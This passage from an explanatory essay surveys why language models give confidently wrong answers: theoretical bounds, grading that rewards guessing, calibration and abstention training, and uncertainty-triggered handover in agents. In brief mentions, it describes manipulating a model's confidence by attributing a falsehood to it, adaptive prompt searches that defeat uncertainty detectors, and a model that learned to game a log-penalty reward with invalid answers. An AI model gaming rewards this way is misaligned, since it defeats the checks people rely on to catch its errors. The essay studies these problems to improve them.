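A second model helps because models often make different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's internal values. This improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every comparison, but an AUROC of 0.80 still leaves many wrong answers ranked above right ones. Any method that looks only for disagreement between the two models would also miss the shared 9.6%.

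Ignorance does not explain all confident errors. *HACK* (2025) finds that when a model has the right answer stored but still answers wrongly, it does so with high certainty in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The earlier *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that the same confident errors recur in different settings and that existing remedies have little effect on them.

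Small changes to the input may not expose these errors either. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, measured how far the internal values of three open-weight models moved under small perturbations. They did not move clearly more for overconfident errors than for confident right answers. A detector that looks for instability would therefore miss some overconfident errors, much as perturbing retinal scans failed to expose many of an image classifier's wrong labels.

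Changing whether a prompt attributes an answer to the user or to the model can also affect the model's confidence a great deal. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, for one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when the same answers were attributed to the model. Someone who controls the conversation could therefore raise the model's confidence in a falsehood by attributing it to the model.

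These experiments are much milder than the adaptive attacks on image classifiers. A comparable attack would search for a prompt that makes a language model give a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score. Stability under small perturbations is no evidence that such prompts are rare.

### Why a text predictor makes things up

A language model first learns to predict a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this stage leads to errors even if every training text is true. They do so by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid.

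Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but wrong ones, and $\hat p(x)$ the probability that the model writes text $x$. We can turn the model into a judge that accepts $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The test for this judge is an even mixture of training texts and wrong texts picked uniformly at random. If $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a wrong text, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

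$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The judge can fail by accepting wrong texts. It accepts a text only if the model writes it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of wrong texts. So if the judge accepts a tenth of all wrong texts, the model writes one of those at least a tenth of the time.

The judge can also wrongly reject training texts when the model gives them too little probability. If the rejected texts make up a tenth of the training data, the model also assigns about a tenth of its probability to texts below the threshold, and $\delta$ measures any difference between the two shares. Valid texts below the threshold have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest goes to wrong texts.

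Birthdays illustrate the result. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.005. No judge can recognise the right date for someone whose birthday never appeared in training. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

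A model can avoid these errors by having a large $\delta$. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because that answer is much rarer in the training texts. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, since a model can usually reduce its training loss by correcting such a mismatch. A model that avoids these errors must therefore be miscalibrated in this sense, so calibration here conflicts with the no-confident-error property rather than just failing to guarantee it.

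The theorem is about errors in general, though, and does not imply that the model assigns them high probability. A calibrated model that has no information about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so a threshold on token probability would flag any date it writes.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that pretrained language models mostly give low probabilities to their wrong answers. On 22,267 factual questions, they made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors (0.2% to 0.5% of the questions), and most of their other errors had low probabilities. The number of high-confidence errors multiplied after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264, and many wrong answers had probabilities of at least 0.95. The pretrained models' uncertainty was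 not high for every error either, but their token probabilities were a much better guide to their errors than those of the post-trained models.

### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so the best strategy is always to guess.

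Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. The second model scores 64 points to the first model's 60, although it gives 36 wrong answers and the first gives none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile if

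$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, but a penalty of 2 makes the break-even confidence two-thirds.) With the 9-point penalty, the model that guesses scores $64 - 36 \times 9 = -260$, while the other still scores 60.

This grading would reward models for abstaining when they are unsure, but it does not require the no-confident-error property. Even a target of 99.9%, which requires a penalty of 999 points, allows some errors. Only an infinite penalty would rule out errors, and then a model that was never completely certain would never answer.

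The proposal also relies on the model having a good internal estimate of $p$. If the model makes the same error every time and treats it as certain, even a very large penalty will not make it abstain when asked. The penalty can help only if training on many such errors teaches the model to recognise them.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward during training. Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the new method, called RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

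$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one at 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the average reward is then $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

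Not every scoring rule has this effect. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared term, an answer with a 20% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence scores −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. In a small guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, while a model trained with the squared term was right 34.4% of the time.

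Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Test | Measure | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
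|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other sets | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

*Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (MIT EECS, 2026), the university's account of this work, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%, which fits the HotpotQA result. On the six other datasets, it fell by about 54%.

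The AUROC gives a lower limit on how many confident errors remain. Suppose a threshold accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Every accepted right answer then has more confidence than every rejected wrong one, so the AUROC is at least $s(1-f)$. It follows that

$$f \ge 1 - \frac{\text{AUROC}}{s}.$$

If an uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.69, a threshold that keeps 95% of the right answers must also accept at least 27% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, about 590 right answers and at least 100 wrong ones would pass the threshold.

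The result is worse on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about obscure facts, where the model's accuracy was 12.1% and its AUROC was 0.60. A threshold that kept 95% of the right answers would accept about 500 right answers and at least 1,400 wrong ones. A stricter threshold would accept fewer wrong answers in both cases, but also reject more right ones.

RLCR is still a large improvement. The model trained with the ordinary reward stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for almost every answer, so nearly all of its errors came with high confidence. But better calibration did not always mean better detection of errors. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the ordinary-reward model's answers was far worse calibrated than RLCR's stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.36, but it was slightly better at ranking errors below right answers, with an AUROC of 0.72.

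Other training methods also leave some confident answers wrong. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training raised the share of correct answers among those with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 from 23.6% to 78.1%, which still left more than a fifth of them wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

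### Training a model to abstain

A simpler method rewards the model for saying "I don't know". In a version that Damani and colleagues tested, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The same threshold applies if a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0.

The resulting model matched RLCR's accuracy of 62.1% on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was 0.31 and its AUROC 0.61. Damani and colleagues told it never to abstain during the test so that they could compare its confidence with the other models' confidence, so these figures do not measure how well it abstains. The figures suggest that the reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. The reward may also stop a model from attempting hard questions that it could have learned to solve.

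*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain when they should, using questions from 20 data sets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of most of that training.

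A model may fail to abstain even when its internal values indicate that it should. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often answer the unsolvable ones anyway. For such errors, a probe on the internal values could be a better guide to when to abstain than the model's own words. But a probe cannot recover information that the model lacks, and Tan and colleagues found that probes also did worse on self-consistent errors.

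### Models in 2026

Recent models answer more factual questions correctly, but they do not always abstain more reliably on the questions they would get wrong. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of the models tested on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall. It ranked only 15th on the benchmark's non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

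This rate can differ widely between models with similar selective risk. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly and 24 wrongly, and declines 6. Another answers 40 correctly and 12 wrongly, and declines 48. Their selective risks are 26% and 23%, but the first model gives a wrong answer to 80% of the questions it fails to get right, and the second to 20%. A model with the no-confident-error property would have a rate of 0%.

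Anthropic reports a similar tradeoff between two of its models. On factual questions answered from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's figures put the hallucination rate of GPT-6 Astra at 4.2%, compared with 12.2% before. We cannot tell from the rate alone whether the model answered more questions correctly or declined more of them, or how confident it was in its remaining errors.

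In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs had to state their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 were at about 80 or more, and only 15 were below 50. Abstaining below 80 would therefore have caught only 47 of these errors.

The share of errors made with high confidence depends on the grading. It fell from 72% to about 50% after a provisional review of the disputed answers, which also reduced the number of errors. Many confident errors remained under every scoring method the audit tried, so these models' stated confidence lacks the no-confident-error property at a threshold of 80. A different score for the same answers might do better.

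### Agents that hand over when unsure

An agent takes a series of actions, and one mistake can spoil everything that follows. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent two language models. A small, cheap model proposes each action. If the small model's uncertainty is above a threshold, a larger model reasons about the situation from scratch and chooses the action instead.

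The paper's most successful uncertainty score is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities in the proposed action. For an action with three tokens of probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this is $-\ln(0.36)/3 = 0.34$. The score requires only one sample, so it adds little computation to each step.

The tests used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and MiniGrid, in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On ALFWorld, the agent matched the success rate of the large model alone while handing only about 15% of its steps to that model. With Qwen3-480B as the large model and Qwen3-80B as the small one, the test cost \$15.39, compared with \$52.44 with the large model throughout.

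On MiniGrid, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 85.5% of episodes by itself and in 95.0% when it could hand over to GPT-5.2 if unsure. Handing over at random raised its success rate to 93.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the better model rather than from choosing when to use it. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 99.0% of episodes, so the agent that handed over when unsure failed about five times as often.

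The uncertainty score also missed many bad steps. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold using 100 ALFWorld episodes with 2,411 steps, 856 of which another language model judged incorrect. They chose a threshold that would hand over about five steps per episode, or 500 in total. Even if all 500 had been incorrect, the small model would have kept control of 356 incorrect steps. The real number was higher, because the score separated correct steps from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.68.

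The agent could still succeed after an incorrect step because many mistakes in ALFWorld can be corrected later. For example, the judge counted a step as incorrect if the agent kept returning to the same room, which wastes time.

On ALFWorld, most handovers came late in an episode, after the small model had taken many steps in the wrong direction and become less certain. This delay would be a greater problem where mistakes are irreversible. The theory of asking for help before a catastrophe requires the agent to ask before it takes the harmful step. A small model that is confident at that step will take it, and the large model will take over only after the damage is done.
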